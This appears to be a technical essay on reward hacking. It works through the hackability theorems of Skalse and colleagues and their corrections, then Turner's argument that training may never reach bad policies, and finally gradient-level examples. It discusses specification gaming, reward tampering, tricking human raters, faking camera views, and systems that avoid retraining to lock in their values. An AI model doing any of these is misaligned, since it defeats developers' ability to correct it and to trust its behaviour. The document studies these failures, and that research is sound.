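To prove this, one only has to find an open set inside each restricted set. Take an optimal deterministic policy and make it act at random a small fraction of the time. Every action now has a positive probability. If the fraction is small enough, the return stays within ε of the best and the main action keeps a probability above δ. Every sufficiently small change to this policy also meets both conditions, so the restricted sets have volume. (The published proof has a slip here. It requires the random fraction to be larger than δ, when it should be smaller than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9 and two actions, a policy that acts at random 95% of the time takes its main action with probability only 0.525.)

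The same goes for the set of all policies within some small distance of a reference policy. However small the distance, the set contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a sufficiently small amount.

The three-action proxy shows all of this. The true rewards for a, b and c were (1, 0.6, 0), and the proxy rewards were (1, 0.5, 0). Consider two policies that almost always choose a.

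| Probabilities of a, b, c | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.02, 0) | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| (0.991, 0, 0.009) | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Moving from the upper policy to the lower one raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Both policies are within 0.01 of the best proxy return, and both choose action a at least 98% of the time.

This inversion is tiny, and no inversion among policies within 0.01 of the best proxy return can lower the true return by more than 0.002 here. But near-optimality does not keep losses small in general. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values all three rooms equally and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 0.99, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy return of 1.98 and a true return of 2.97. A robot that always cleans just the attic and the bedroom has a proxy return of 2 and a true return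 of 2. Both policies are nearly optimal under the proxy and nearly deterministic, yet switching from the first to the second loses about a third of the true return.

Staying close to a reference policy limits the size of the loss but does not make the proxy unhackable. The loss is limited because small changes in action probabilities can only change the return a little.

The conclusions change abruptly at the limits. If ε is exactly 0, only the policies that are optimal under the proxy remain. They all have the same proxy return, so the proxy is trivial on this set and doesn't distinguish the robot that cleans the whole house from the one that skips the kitchen. If δ is exactly 1, only the finitely many deterministic policies remain.

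### Finite sets

As published, Theorem 2 of the same paper states that if a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to that reward but not equivalent to it. The condition turned out to be slightly too weak, but the idea of the proof is sound, and the two-state environment illustrates it.

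Suppose the true reward is 0 for staying in state 0, 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1, 2 for moving from state 1 to state 0, and 2 for staying in state 1. We gradually lower the reward for every step that ends in state 1. The table gives the returns of the four deterministic policies under the true reward and with those rewards lowered by 1 and by 1.5.

| Policy | (0, 4, 2, 2) | (0, 3, 2, 1) | (0, 2.5, 2, 0.5) |
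|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always stay put | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always go to 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Always switch | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |

While the reduction is below 1, the order of the policies doesn't change, so the altered reward is equivalent to the true one. At exactly 1, "always go to 0" and "always stay put" tie. Above 1, their order reverses and the altered reward becomes hackable. The reward with a reduction of exactly 1 is the proxy the theorem guarantees, because it makes only those two policies tie and doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

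For the general case, Skalse and colleagues move the reward continuously from the true reward to its negative. By the end of the path every strict ranking has reversed, and because returns change continuously, each ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses. If the true reward has no ties, one can simply stop at the first one. (If it already has ties, a small change that breaks one of them will also do.)

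The path must avoid trivial rewards, or the first tie might be between all the policies at once. Halfway along the straight line from a reward to its negative, every reward is zero, so the proof needs a different path.

The resulting proxy is safe only for these four policies. "Always stay put" has a return of 1 under the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) and 2 under the true reward. A policy that always returns from state 1 to state 0, and leaves state 0 with probability 0.1 at each step, has a proxy return of about 1.57 and a true return of about 1.71. Switching from "always stay put" to this policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Theorem 1 implies that some such switch must exist.

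### Visit counts on a single line

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected Theorem 2 in 2026. The theorem requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line.

The problem is in the step that connects the true reward to its negative by a path that avoids trivial rewards. A reward is trivial on a policy set when every policy in the set gets the same return, which means that every difference between two policies' visit counts has zero return. If the set has only one independent difference, this is a single equation, and the trivial rewards divide the space of rewards in two. The true reward and its negative are on opposite sides, so every path between them passes through a trivial reward. With two independent differences, the trivial rewards no longer divide the space, and a path can go around them. The original proof treats two different visit-count vectors as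 giving two equations, but they give only one, because triviality requires the two returns to be equal, whatever their common value.

Proposition 2 of the 2026 paper shows that the theorem really does fail on a line. Pick two policies π₀ and π₁ on the line with different visit counts. The visit counts of any other policy π are those of π₀ plus some multiple c of the difference between π₁ and π₀, so

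J(π) = J(π₀) + c × (J(π₁) − J(π₀)).

The multiple c depends on the policy but not on the reward, so a reward affects the ranking only through the sign of J(π₁) − J(π₀). The proxy and the true reward are equivalent if they give this difference the same sign, and hackable if they give it opposite signs. If the difference is zero under either reward, that reward is trivial.

The paper calls the omission of this condition a minor oversight and the condition itself easy to satisfy in practice. That is fair for the set of all deterministic policies, but sets on a line are not unusual. Any two policies with different visit counts form one, so the theorem never applies when a developer compares only an old system with a new one. Policies that differ only in how often they choose one action over another in a single state also lie on a line, no matter how many values of that probability a developer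 tries.

When the policies lie on a line, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward. Such safe proxies are still common. About half of all possible proxies are equivalent to a given non-trivial true reward, because they only have to increase in the same direction along the line.

The same paper has a similar result about imperfect models of an environment. Here, an inversion means that the model and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders. Non-collinear visit counts do not guarantee that an interesting safe model exists on a finite set of policies. The paper's counterexample has two states, with one rewarded action in each, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. Every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can get the order wrong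 and no interesting safe model exists.

### When the true reward can be made coarser

Theorem 2 guarantees an unhackable proxy, but that proxy may distinguish between policies that the true reward ranks equally, which a simplification is not allowed to do. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives the condition under which a reward has a non-trivial simplification.

Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ. Let T be the number of independent directions among all the differences in visit counts between pairs of policies that tie under the true reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2.

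Apart from changes that don't affect the ranking, rewards vary in D dimensions. Each independent tie removes one, so rewards that keep all T ties vary in D − T dimensions. If only one dimension is left, the reward can be rescaled or reversed, but neither produces a new tie unless the reward shrinks to zero. With two dimensions left, the reward can rotate until a new tie appears.

In the two-state environment, visit counts vary within a quadrilateral, so D is 2 and a reward is a direction in a plane. The four deterministic policies form six pairs, and each pair ties in two opposite directions, so a full turn contains 12 directions with a tie. The order of the policies stays fixed between neighbouring ties, so rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) count 24 achievable orderings in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a workshop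 version of the paper, but they include the 12 that have a tie.

Each strict ordering lies between two orderings that contain a tie, so it has two non-trivial simplifications. For the true reward (0, 4, 2, 2), one makes the two worst policies tie and the other makes the two best policies tie. Neither makes the middle two, "always stay put" and "always go to 1", tie. In this environment, the returns of "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" must add up to 1.5 times the return of "always stay put" plus half the return of "always switch". If the middle two had the same return, the return of "always go to 0" would be halfway between theirs and that of "always switch", so "always go to 0" would no longer be the worst policy.

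The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) already has one tie (T = 1), and D − 2 = 0, so it has no non-trivial simplification. Any further tie would make all four policies equal.

The paper defines dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors, which is three for the four visit-count vectors in this example. But setting D to 3 would wrongly imply that (0, 3, 2, 1) has a simplification. D has to count the linearly independent differences between the vectors. Corollary 3, under which a simplification exists whenever all returns are different, needs the same correction. It fails for any set of two policies, because the only possible tie is trivial.

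Whether a simplification exists also depends on which proxies the designer can write. Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy must assign a value to each room and add the values up. To keep the ties between single rooms, the proxy must give every room the same value, so it is either trivial or a rescaled copy of the true reward. If the proxy could instead assign a separate value to each combination of rooms, it could give cleaning two rooms the same value as cleaning one, which would be a simplification.

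When each room adds a fixed amount to the reward, a tie between one pair of policies also creates ties between others. If the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the other two rooms are clean, the attic's value has to be zero, so it doesn't matter in any other combination either. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this kind of simplification flattens into a square.

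### Infinite sets without volume

Neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 covers sets that contain infinitely many policies but have no volume. The paper gives two examples of such sets, one that allows unhackable reward pairs and one that doesn't. It prints the same formula for both examples, but the workshop version by Skalse and colleagues has the correct formulas.

In this example, the three actions a, b and c again have true rewards (1, 0.6, 0), and the proxy (1, 0, 0) rewards only a. The available policies are "always choose a" and every mixture of b and c. All the mixtures have a proxy return of 0 and a true return of at most 0.6, while "always choose a" has a return of 1 under both. The proxy is therefore a simplification of the true reward on this infinite set.

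Now suppose that the available policies are all the mixtures of any two actions. These policies form the three edges of a triangle, and the edges still have no area. "Always choose b" has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 0.6. Choosing a with probability 0.3 and c otherwise gives a return of 0.3 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the mixture above "always choose b", even though the mixture has the lower true return.

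Every other proxy is also hackable on the edges, unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Choosing a with probability 0.6 and c otherwise has the same true return as always choosing b. If a proxy ranks one of these policies higher, shifting a little probability between a and c can make the true reward rank them the other way without changing the proxy's ranking. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same tie, and a non-trivial proxy with this tie is equivalent to the true reward or its exact reverse. The edges therefore rule out the same proxies as the whole triangle.

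Two rewards can also be hackable on one curve of policies and unhackable on another. In the two-state environment, the policies that go to state 1 with probability p at every step have a return of 1 + 6p − 4p² under the reward (0, 3, 2, 1). This return rises until p = 0.75 and then falls. A proxy that gives 1 for every step in state 1 has a return of 0.5 + p, which keeps rising until p = 1. The two rewards are equivalent on the policies with p up to 0.75. They are hackable on the whole curve, because going from p = 0.75 to p = 1 raises the proxy return from 1.25 to 1.5 and lowers the true return from 3.25 to 3. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for infinite sets without volume.

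### Finding a safe proxy

Theorem 2 is of limited use to a designer because it shows only that some safe proxy exists for each true reward, not whether a particular proxy is safe. The proof constructs its proxy by starting at the true reward and changing it until the first tie between policies. This requires the true reward, so a designer who could do it could train on the true reward instead.

Skalse later played down the finite result for a related reason. It holds essentially because a slight change to the true reward can produce another reward that is almost the same on the given policies, which is unlikely to help much in practice. The four-policy example is a partial exception, since the reward has to rotate by about 18 degrees to get from (0, 4, 2, 2) to (0, 3, 2, 1). But small environments are misleading. Ten states and four actions already give about a million deterministic policies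 and 550 billion pairs of them. Many of those pairs have nearly equal returns, so a very small change to the reward is usually enough to create a tie, and a slightly larger one creates an inversion.

The proxy that is guaranteed to exist may also be nearly useless. Suppose a robot acts only once and has a thousand possible actions, all with different true rewards. A proxy that gives 0 to the worst action and 1 to all the others is non-trivial and unhackable on the deterministic policies, but it gives the second-worst action the same reward as the best.

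Finite sets of policies allow some tolerance for error in the proxy. There is none over all policies, but over the four deterministic policies a proxy can point up to about 11 degrees away from (0, 4, 2, 2), in the plane where visit counts vary, and still rank them all correctly. This tolerance matters more than the existence of an unhackable proxy at the exact point where two policies tie, because a designer would hit that point only by luck.

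The tolerance helps only if the proxy is already close to the true reward. If the four numbers in the proxy were drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy would have about an 8% chance of being equivalent to (0, 4, 2, 2) and would otherwise almost certainly be hackable. Cutting the policy set from infinitely many to four therefore lowers the probability that such a proxy is hackable from 100% to about 92%.

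Checking whether a proxy is safe requires comparing its ranking of policies with the true ranking. The cleaning robot's owner can do this for three rooms and eight policies. With 20 rooms there are over a million combinations, and the owner would have to know how much each is worth. An owner who forgot to mention the kitchen can't tell from the proxy alone whether the omission is harmless. It is harmless on the eight deterministic policies if all the rooms matter equally, but not if the kitchen is worth more than all the other rooms together.

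The comparison is more practical when there are only a few policies. Suppose a developer has five finished systems and uses the proxy only to choose among them. If the proxy return of each is within 0.1 of its true return, and the true returns are all more than 0.2 apart, the proxy must rank them correctly. But this result doesn't cover the training that produced the systems, which compared many other policies.

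Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the set of possible policies or controlling optimisation, for instance by stopping it early. Their results show that limiting the set is hard if the aim is to have no inversions at all. Ruling out bad policies, random policies or policies far from a reference is not enough, and a finite set helps only if the proxy happens to rank every policy in it correctly. Gradient training also limits the set, but nobody lists the policies that remain, so any argument that they are safe has to be based on how training works.

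## The argument that training never reaches the bad policies

One influential argument that a flawed proxy may do no harm is about what a reward does during training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), says that most people treat a reward as a description of what the designer wants and expect a well-trained system to pursue it. Turner instead regards it as a reinforcement schedule, a rule for when to strengthen whatever the system has been doing. Neither this essay nor its sequel from the same year, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, discusses the hackability theorems. But if Turner is right, a reward could rank a great many policies wrongly and still train a good one.

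### Reward as a reinforcement schedule

Turner's main example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever the robot succeeds, and each press triggers an update that makes it more likely to act the same way in similar situations. While the robot is collecting rubbish, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens that processing. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But Turner sees no reason why it would press the button the first time, because its training so far has strengthened rubbish collection, not the pursuit of updates.

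The essay's title is therefore a claim about motives. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and doubts that training normally produces such a system. In reply to the objection that training selects for high reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with high reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training that favours reaching the goal also favours reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success, yet people care about many other things.

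The sequel compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. (A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and Turner uses the term more or less interchangeably with reward.) For example, a trainer may start teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. Paw-lifting is a hackable proxy for standing up on command, because a dog that lifts its paws all day earns more treats than one that stands up only when told to. The trainer can still use this proxy and change it once the dog has learned the movement.

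Turner has since narrowed the first essay. In November 2022, Turner withdrew its original claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, as not true in general. In the revised version, Turner argues that training uses reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023, Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. These methods include PPO, a popular algorithm for training language models.

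### Convergence and exploration

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to eventually find an optimal policy. One is value iteration, which keeps a table of how much reward the system can expect from each state onwards. It repeatedly updates each entry using the entries of neighbouring states, so a very large reward in a distant state spreads back through the table until it affects choices everywhere. In Turner's example, if taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send the system there.

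Turner argues that such proofs don't apply to real training, because their conditions require a system to explore far more than it safely could. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Tadepalli, also notes that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal under their reward.

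This point weakens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, which needs optimisation to run to its limit, but not Theorem 1, which assumes nothing about the optimiser. Anyone who wants to disregard the theorem for trained networks has to show that training avoids the policies the proxy badly overrates.

### The argument in steps

Applied to hackable proxies, Turner's view suggests this argument:

1. A reward affects a network only through the updates that training computes from it.
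2. Training computes those updates only from situations the network has visited.
3. Real training doesn't visit everything, so theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy don't apply.
4. An inversion does harm only if training takes the network from the better policy to the worse one.
5. Training doesn't approach the policies that the proxy badly overrates.
6. So the fact that a proxy is hackable is no reason to expect harm from training on it.

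The first three steps are Turner's. The last three are a reconstruction, and Turner doesn't claim that the fifth holds for every proxy.

The fifth step is false of inversions in general. If a proxy is hackable over all policies, every policy that gives each action some probability has inversions right next to it, and networks trained by policy gradients usually have such policies. It may still be true that the nearby inversions are tiny and that the steps training takes don't add up to a large loss. This depends on how the network learns. If the cleaning robot had a separate habit for each room, training it on the attic and bedroom would on average not change its kitchen habit. But if the rooms competed for its battery, training could gradually lead it to neglect the kitchen.

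There is also a gap between the third step and the fifth, because the first three steps are about situations and the fifth is about policies. An update computed from one situation changes what the network does in others. Oliver Sourbut notes in a comment on the first essay that training can't reinforce an action the system has never tried, except as a side effect of generalisation. This exception is large for neural networks. A network could start to behave badly in a situation where the reward had never scored its behaviour. Turner would probably agree, since the sequel describes controlling how an AI system generalises as the hard part of alignment. But the gap means that incomplete exploration can't establish the fifth step by itself.

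### Good behaviour along the training path

Turner argues that a network that has already learned good behaviour will not seek out bad policies. The sequel contrasts this with two guarantees that the researcher Daniel Ziegler would like: that people can evaluate every possible training situation the AI system can understand, and that the system makes at least a non-catastrophic decision in every situation it could meet after training. Turner considers both unnecessary, noting that probably no human has ever behaved adequately in every possible situation. Turner cares more about "on-trajectory properties", which concern the situations a system will actually enter. If a system is nice to begin with and wants to stay that way, Turner doesn't worry about bad situations that it wouldn't choose to enter.

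Unhackability is close to the kind of guarantee that Turner rejects, since it also covers policies that training would never visit.

The sequel illustrates the difference with a robot that navigates mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button if the robot seems to reach the coin legitimately. The robot could earn the same reward by replacing the window with a convincing video while it touched a silver coin. Turner says this doesn't matter if training produces a robot that goes for gold coins. Turner also argues that every physical reward has this kind of flaw, because a system with enough control over the world could always change the number that the reward process outputs. Turner concludes that alignment can't depend on having a perfect reward.

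Turner wrote the example as a dialogue with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who confirmed that it represented his views reasonably well. In it, Hubinger concedes that the fake video is technically irrelevant if training produces the right robot. But he expects that in practice training would need more reward data to rule out silver coins, and possibly deception. He cites an incident that Skalse and colleagues also mention, in which a robot learned to fool the reward model by placing itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Training did reach the bad policy in that case, and the robot didn't need a sophisticated plan.

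David Udell compares training to raising children, in a passage Turner quotes with approval. Parents who wanted a childhood that would be safe for a child of unlimited talent would have to check every game and every bit of praise for perverse ways of winning, in case the child became good enough to find one. Udell thinks this would be an odd way to raise a child. Parents can encourage behaviour in a five-year-old that they wouldn't want an adult to perfect, because the child will outgrow it. Children can also avoid experiences that would change what they care about.

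The comparison makes a fair point about temporary incentives, but it is weaker evidence that flawed rewards are safe for networks. Children share most of their inborn dispositions with their parents, and Udell's account gives these dispositions a large role. Turner acknowledges such differences between people and AI systems, and estimates that human values provide about one bit of evidence, which would double the odds in favour of Turner's view. That estimate seems reasonable, or perhaps a little generous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputed the first essay in its comments, doubts that human desires come only from reinforcement. If other processes produced our fear of death or our love for our children, we can learn little from these desires about what a reward does to a network.

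### Errors in the situations that training explores

Christiano mainly objects to the idea that gradient training would overlook a policy that earns more reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so Christiano expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time. In a longer version of the comment, Christiano adds that gradient descent often produces abilities that a network lacked at first. For example, the language model GPT-3 presumably began with statistical associations between words and only later came to process their meanings. Turner replies that GPT-3 learned from examples of the correct output, which show the direction of improvement even when the network is doing something else, whereas a reward only scores what the network did.

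Christiano argues that incomplete exploration doesn't answer this objection unless the reward matches the task perfectly in practice. Suppose training never visits the situation in which the robot could fake the video, but the person behind the glass misjudges one ordinary run in twenty. The robot can learn to exploit those misjudgements without any unusual exploration. Christiano calls a perfect match "an extremely strong condition" and says that Turner's essay should have mentioned this condition if its argument depended on it.

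In the terms of the hackability theorems, Christiano asks whether the proxy is at least roughly unhackable on the policies that training can reach. In comments on a draft of the sequel, Christiano clarified that, on reachable states, a reward only needs to correlate with what people value, closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. This brings the two positions closer together, since both allow errors in places that training never reaches, but they still differ over how likely it is that the remaining errors are harmless.

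Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, distinguishes two ways a reward can be wrong. It might match the task almost perfectly in ordinary situations but be hugely wrong in a few strange ones, such as when the system takes control of the reward process. In that case, Finnveden finds it plausible that a system could learn the task and stay away from the strange situations. The reward might instead differ slightly from the task nearly everywhere. For example, if human ratings provide the reward, a system can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. Finnveden finds Turner's conclusion less plausible in this second case.

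This is probably the best objection to the fifth step, because we should expect a reward fitted to noisy ratings to have small errors everywhere. Suppose raters score confident answers a little higher than equally accurate cautious ones. Nearly every batch of training data will contain both kinds, so training will keep pushing towards confidence until something stops it. The theorems don't determine how much accuracy is lost, and it might be very little. But the argument from unexplored situations doesn't apply here, because the system has explored all of these situations.

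Steven Byrnes, a researcher who broadly agrees with Turner, replied that a policy with slightly higher reward doesn't always win. Regularisation penalises some networks more than others during training, so it could favour one policy even if another systematically earned a little more reward, depending on the details of the algorithm. This is correct, but the protection then comes from the developers' choice of algorithm, and they would need to know that the penalty was strong enough to outweigh the errors in their particular reward.

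### Systems that avoid being retrained

Byrnes also explains how a system could keep valuing a task even if the reward doesn't match it perfectly. If reward and task completion go together in the first situations the system meets, it may come to want the task, the reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mainly wants the task, and later becomes clever enough to understand its own training, it may deliberately avoid situations where reward doesn't match task completion. People similarly avoid addictive drugs because they know they would enjoy them and then want different things from what they want now. On this account, exploration is incomplete partly because the system chooses to avoid some situations.

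Turner gives the example of a system that has learned to collect raspberries, for a reward of 1 each, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it took the blueberry, training would teach it to seek blueberries, and it would collect fewer raspberries. So, Turner argues, a system that could foresee this would leave the blueberry alone. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that a system able to predict its own updates could also predict the larger reward, and would take it. Cannell was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, would take the blueberry. I think Cannell is likely right about planners built to maximise predicted reward, but the essay's later restriction to model-free methods excludes them.

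Daniel Filan wrote a version of the story about human approval, and Turner signed off on it. A system earns a reward of 1 when a person approves of what it did and 0 otherwise. Honest behaviour earns approval first, so training reinforces it. Later the system realises that tricking the person would also earn approval, but it avoids doing so because it doesn't want to become a system that tricks people. Training therefore never reaches the policies that exploit the proxy, even though the proxy is hackable throughout.

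Filan doubts this, because training in a complicated environment also rewards a tendency to try new things in case they turn out well, and that tendency would lead the system towards subtle manipulation. Turner answers that the tendency would become more selective. People are curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime, perhaps because they have learned to avoid experiments that would change them for the worse.

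None of this can apply to a system that doesn't understand its own training, so it gives no protection early on. It also works only if the errors are in situations that the system can recognise and avoid. In Finnveden's case, there are small errors everywhere, so the system can't avoid them.

A system that can protect good values from training can also protect bad ones. Turner acknowledges in a footnote to the sequel that a clever system that had settled on bad values could probably avoid the updates that would correct them. Byrnes says the point about deliberate avoidance isn't an argument for safety, and worries that systems might lock in their values before the programmers have got them right. The fifth step therefore depends on the network learning the right behaviour before training can reach the bad policies. Turner recommends concentrating on the early and middle stages of training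 for much the same reason.

### Ignorance about the path

Skalse and colleagues assumed nothing about the path that training takes because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, and Turner agrees that it is. According to the sequel, people probably won't have a precise theory of how training shapes a network by the time they need one. Turner still sees the shift from judging rewards to studying how they shape networks as a reason for optimism, because many of the old arguments for pessimism depended on the assumption that a system would search for errors in its reward. One reader of the sequel accepted the chisel comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a loss function doesn't determine what the network ends up pursuing, developers have even less control over the result than they thought.

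The reader's worry seems right about guarantees. If a proxy were unhackable, a developer could ignore the path training takes, but Theorem 1 shows that unhackability is almost never available over all policies. A developer could also tolerate a hackable proxy given a good theory of that path, and Turner offers a research programme that might one day provide one. Until then, the claim that training will probably not reach the bad policies is a prediction about a particular system, and it needs evidence.

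The two sides' practical conclusions are closer than the argument suggests. Skalse and colleagues infer from their results that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy, rather than as specifications to optimise, because optimising an imperfect specification could go wrong. Turner holds nearly the same view, but for a different reason: Turner claims that rewards were never specifications.

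### Reward optimisation and specification gaming

As reports of reward hacking by language models multiplied, people asked whether those reports refuted Turner's first essay. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to earn a high score, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The essay was about reward optimisation, but Turner considers nearly all the reported cases specification gaming, citing an experiment in which a model very rarely tampered with its reward.

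Turner adds that it is hard to tell the two apart by reading what a model writes. A model that mentions wanting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

The clarification includes a concession about language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore already be present for training to strengthen. In 2022 Turner had argued that a system could only come to pursue reward above all if it did so early in training, when it would not yet have a concept of reward. Turner no longer endorses that argument and now considers reward optimisation more likely than before. Models might also pick up from their training text the idea that clever AI systems pursue reward, and act accordingly.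 It would probably also be easy to produce a reward optimiser on purpose.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that pursues reward over its task. Turner has said a published result would disprove this if it showed a system choosing a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, and it could not have been given instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward.

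The hackability theorems rank policies by return, regardless of motive. Consider a network that trains on programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the proxy. An honest program passes eight tests out of ten and works on most other inputs. A program with the ten expected answers written into it passes every test and works on nothing else. The two programs form an inversion, because the second scores higher on the proxy and the first scores higher on the true reward. One network might write the second program out of habit, and another because it predicted the reward. If the two networks give every action the same probability in every state, they are the same policy by definition and have the same return under both rewards.

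So Turner could be entirely right about the goals networks learn without supporting the claim that training stays away from bad policies. In specification gaming, training has reached a policy whose proxy reward overstates how good it is. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering with the reward as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward could in principle forbid it if the state recorded the effects of tampering.

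Motives matter again when the network leaves the training environment. A network that has only learned to write expected answers into programs may do nothing worse when given access to the code that computes its reward, while a network that wants reward may rewrite that code. The two could have had identical returns under both rewards throughout training.

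## Which policies gradient training can produce

Whether training reaches the policies that a proxy overrates depends on what the network can represent, the direction of each update and which actions the network samples. Changing the proxy also changes which policies training reaches. Small cases can be worked out exactly. Calculations below without a named source are original.

### Networks with too few parameters

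Theorem 1 requires a policy set with volume, but the set of policies a large network can express has none. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) has about 10^94 possible 20-token responses to a single prompt, so the space of policies has about 10^94 dimensions for that prompt alone. A network with a trillion parameters can move in at most 10^12 independent directions. The policies it can express therefore have zero volume in policy space, and Theorem 1 does not apply as stated.

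This helps less than one might hope. Let g_R be the gradient of the true return with respect to the network's parameters, and g_P the gradient of the proxy return. Suppose neither is zero and they don't point in exactly the same direction. Then the direction

v = g_R/|g_R| − g_P/|g_P|

raises the true return and lowers the proxy return, just as the matching direction did among visit counts. By the local lemma in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which only needs returns to change smoothly, small steps along v and against it give two networks that form an inversion. It makes no difference that the network covers almost none of policy space, because both networks are on the sheet.

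If the network can move in k independent directions, the two gradients line up only if k − 1 separate equations hold. With one parameter, there are no equations to satisfy, so the gradients always point the same way or opposite ways. Exact alignment would be very unlikely in a network with a million parameters unless the architecture forced it.

A network's architecture can make a proxy reward unhackable. Suppose the cleaning robot's network has one output for the attic and a single shared output for the bedroom and kitchen, so that it always cleans both of those rooms or neither. For the attic, bedroom and kitchen, the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 2, 0]. If the robot cleans the attic with probability p and the other two rooms with probability q, both returns equal p + 2q. The proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, yet it correctly ranks every policy this robot can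 express, although it is hackable over the set of all policies. This works only because the robot can't clean the bedroom without the kitchen, so the proxy would become hackable if an engineer added a third output to control each room separately.

The argument with v also does not cover a network at which g_P is zero, as it is when training has converged. But if the network is at a strict local maximum of the proxy return and g_R is not zero, a small step along g_R raises the true return and lowers the proxy return, so there is an inversion there too.

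### The angle between two gradients

Whether training moves from the better network in such an inversion to the worse one depends on the update. A plain gradient step adds η × g_P to the parameters, where η is a small learning rate. The true return then changes by about

η × (g_R · g_P) = η × |g_R| × |g_P| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. This is negative only if θ is above 90 degrees, whereas hackability needs only an angle above zero. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the proxy is hackable and a small step on it still improves the true return.

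The angle depends on the current parameters, so a proxy can be helpful early in a run and harmful later. The calculation also assumes small steps. A large step can overshoot and lower the true return even when the angle is acute.

Developers of large networks rarely take plain gradient steps. Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. An optimiser of this kind multiplies g_P by some matrix M before the step. The relevant quantity is then g_R · (M g_P), which can differ in sign from g_R · g_P.

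In one example, a policy chooses among three actions, a, b and c, each with its own adjustable score, or logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. For a, b and c respectively, the true rewards are (1, 0.9, 0), the proxy rewards are (1, 0.1, 0), and the current probabilities are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

| | Logit of a | Logit of b | Logit of c |
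|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gradient | 0.082 | −0.064 | −0.018 |
| True gradient | 0.018 | 0.064 | −0.082 |

The inner product of the two rows is about −0.001 and the angle between them is about 96 degrees, so a plain gradient step lowers the true return, even though both rewards rank a above b above c. Lowering the logit of b shifts probability to c as well as to a, and the true reward for b is almost as high as for a.

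Adam's first step moves every logit by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the logit for a rises and the logits for b and c fall. The true return changes in proportion to 0.018 − 0.064 + 0.082 = 0.036, so it rises. Two developers with the same network, proxy and data would see the true return move in opposite directions on the first step because they chose different optimisers.

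In this example, plain gradient steps lower the true return only slightly, from 0.820 to about 0.818, before it starts to climb towards 1. But whenever the two gradients are non-zero and don't point in the same direction, there is some M for which a small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Adding a strong enough stretch along the direction v to plain gradient descent gives one such M. Local hackability therefore means only that some optimiser would lose true return here, so a developer can't infer from it whether theirs would. Apart from its averaging over past steps, Adam only rescales each parameter's gradient separately. It can therefore lose true return only if the two gradients have opposite signs for at least one parameter, which is almost certain in a network with billions of parameters.

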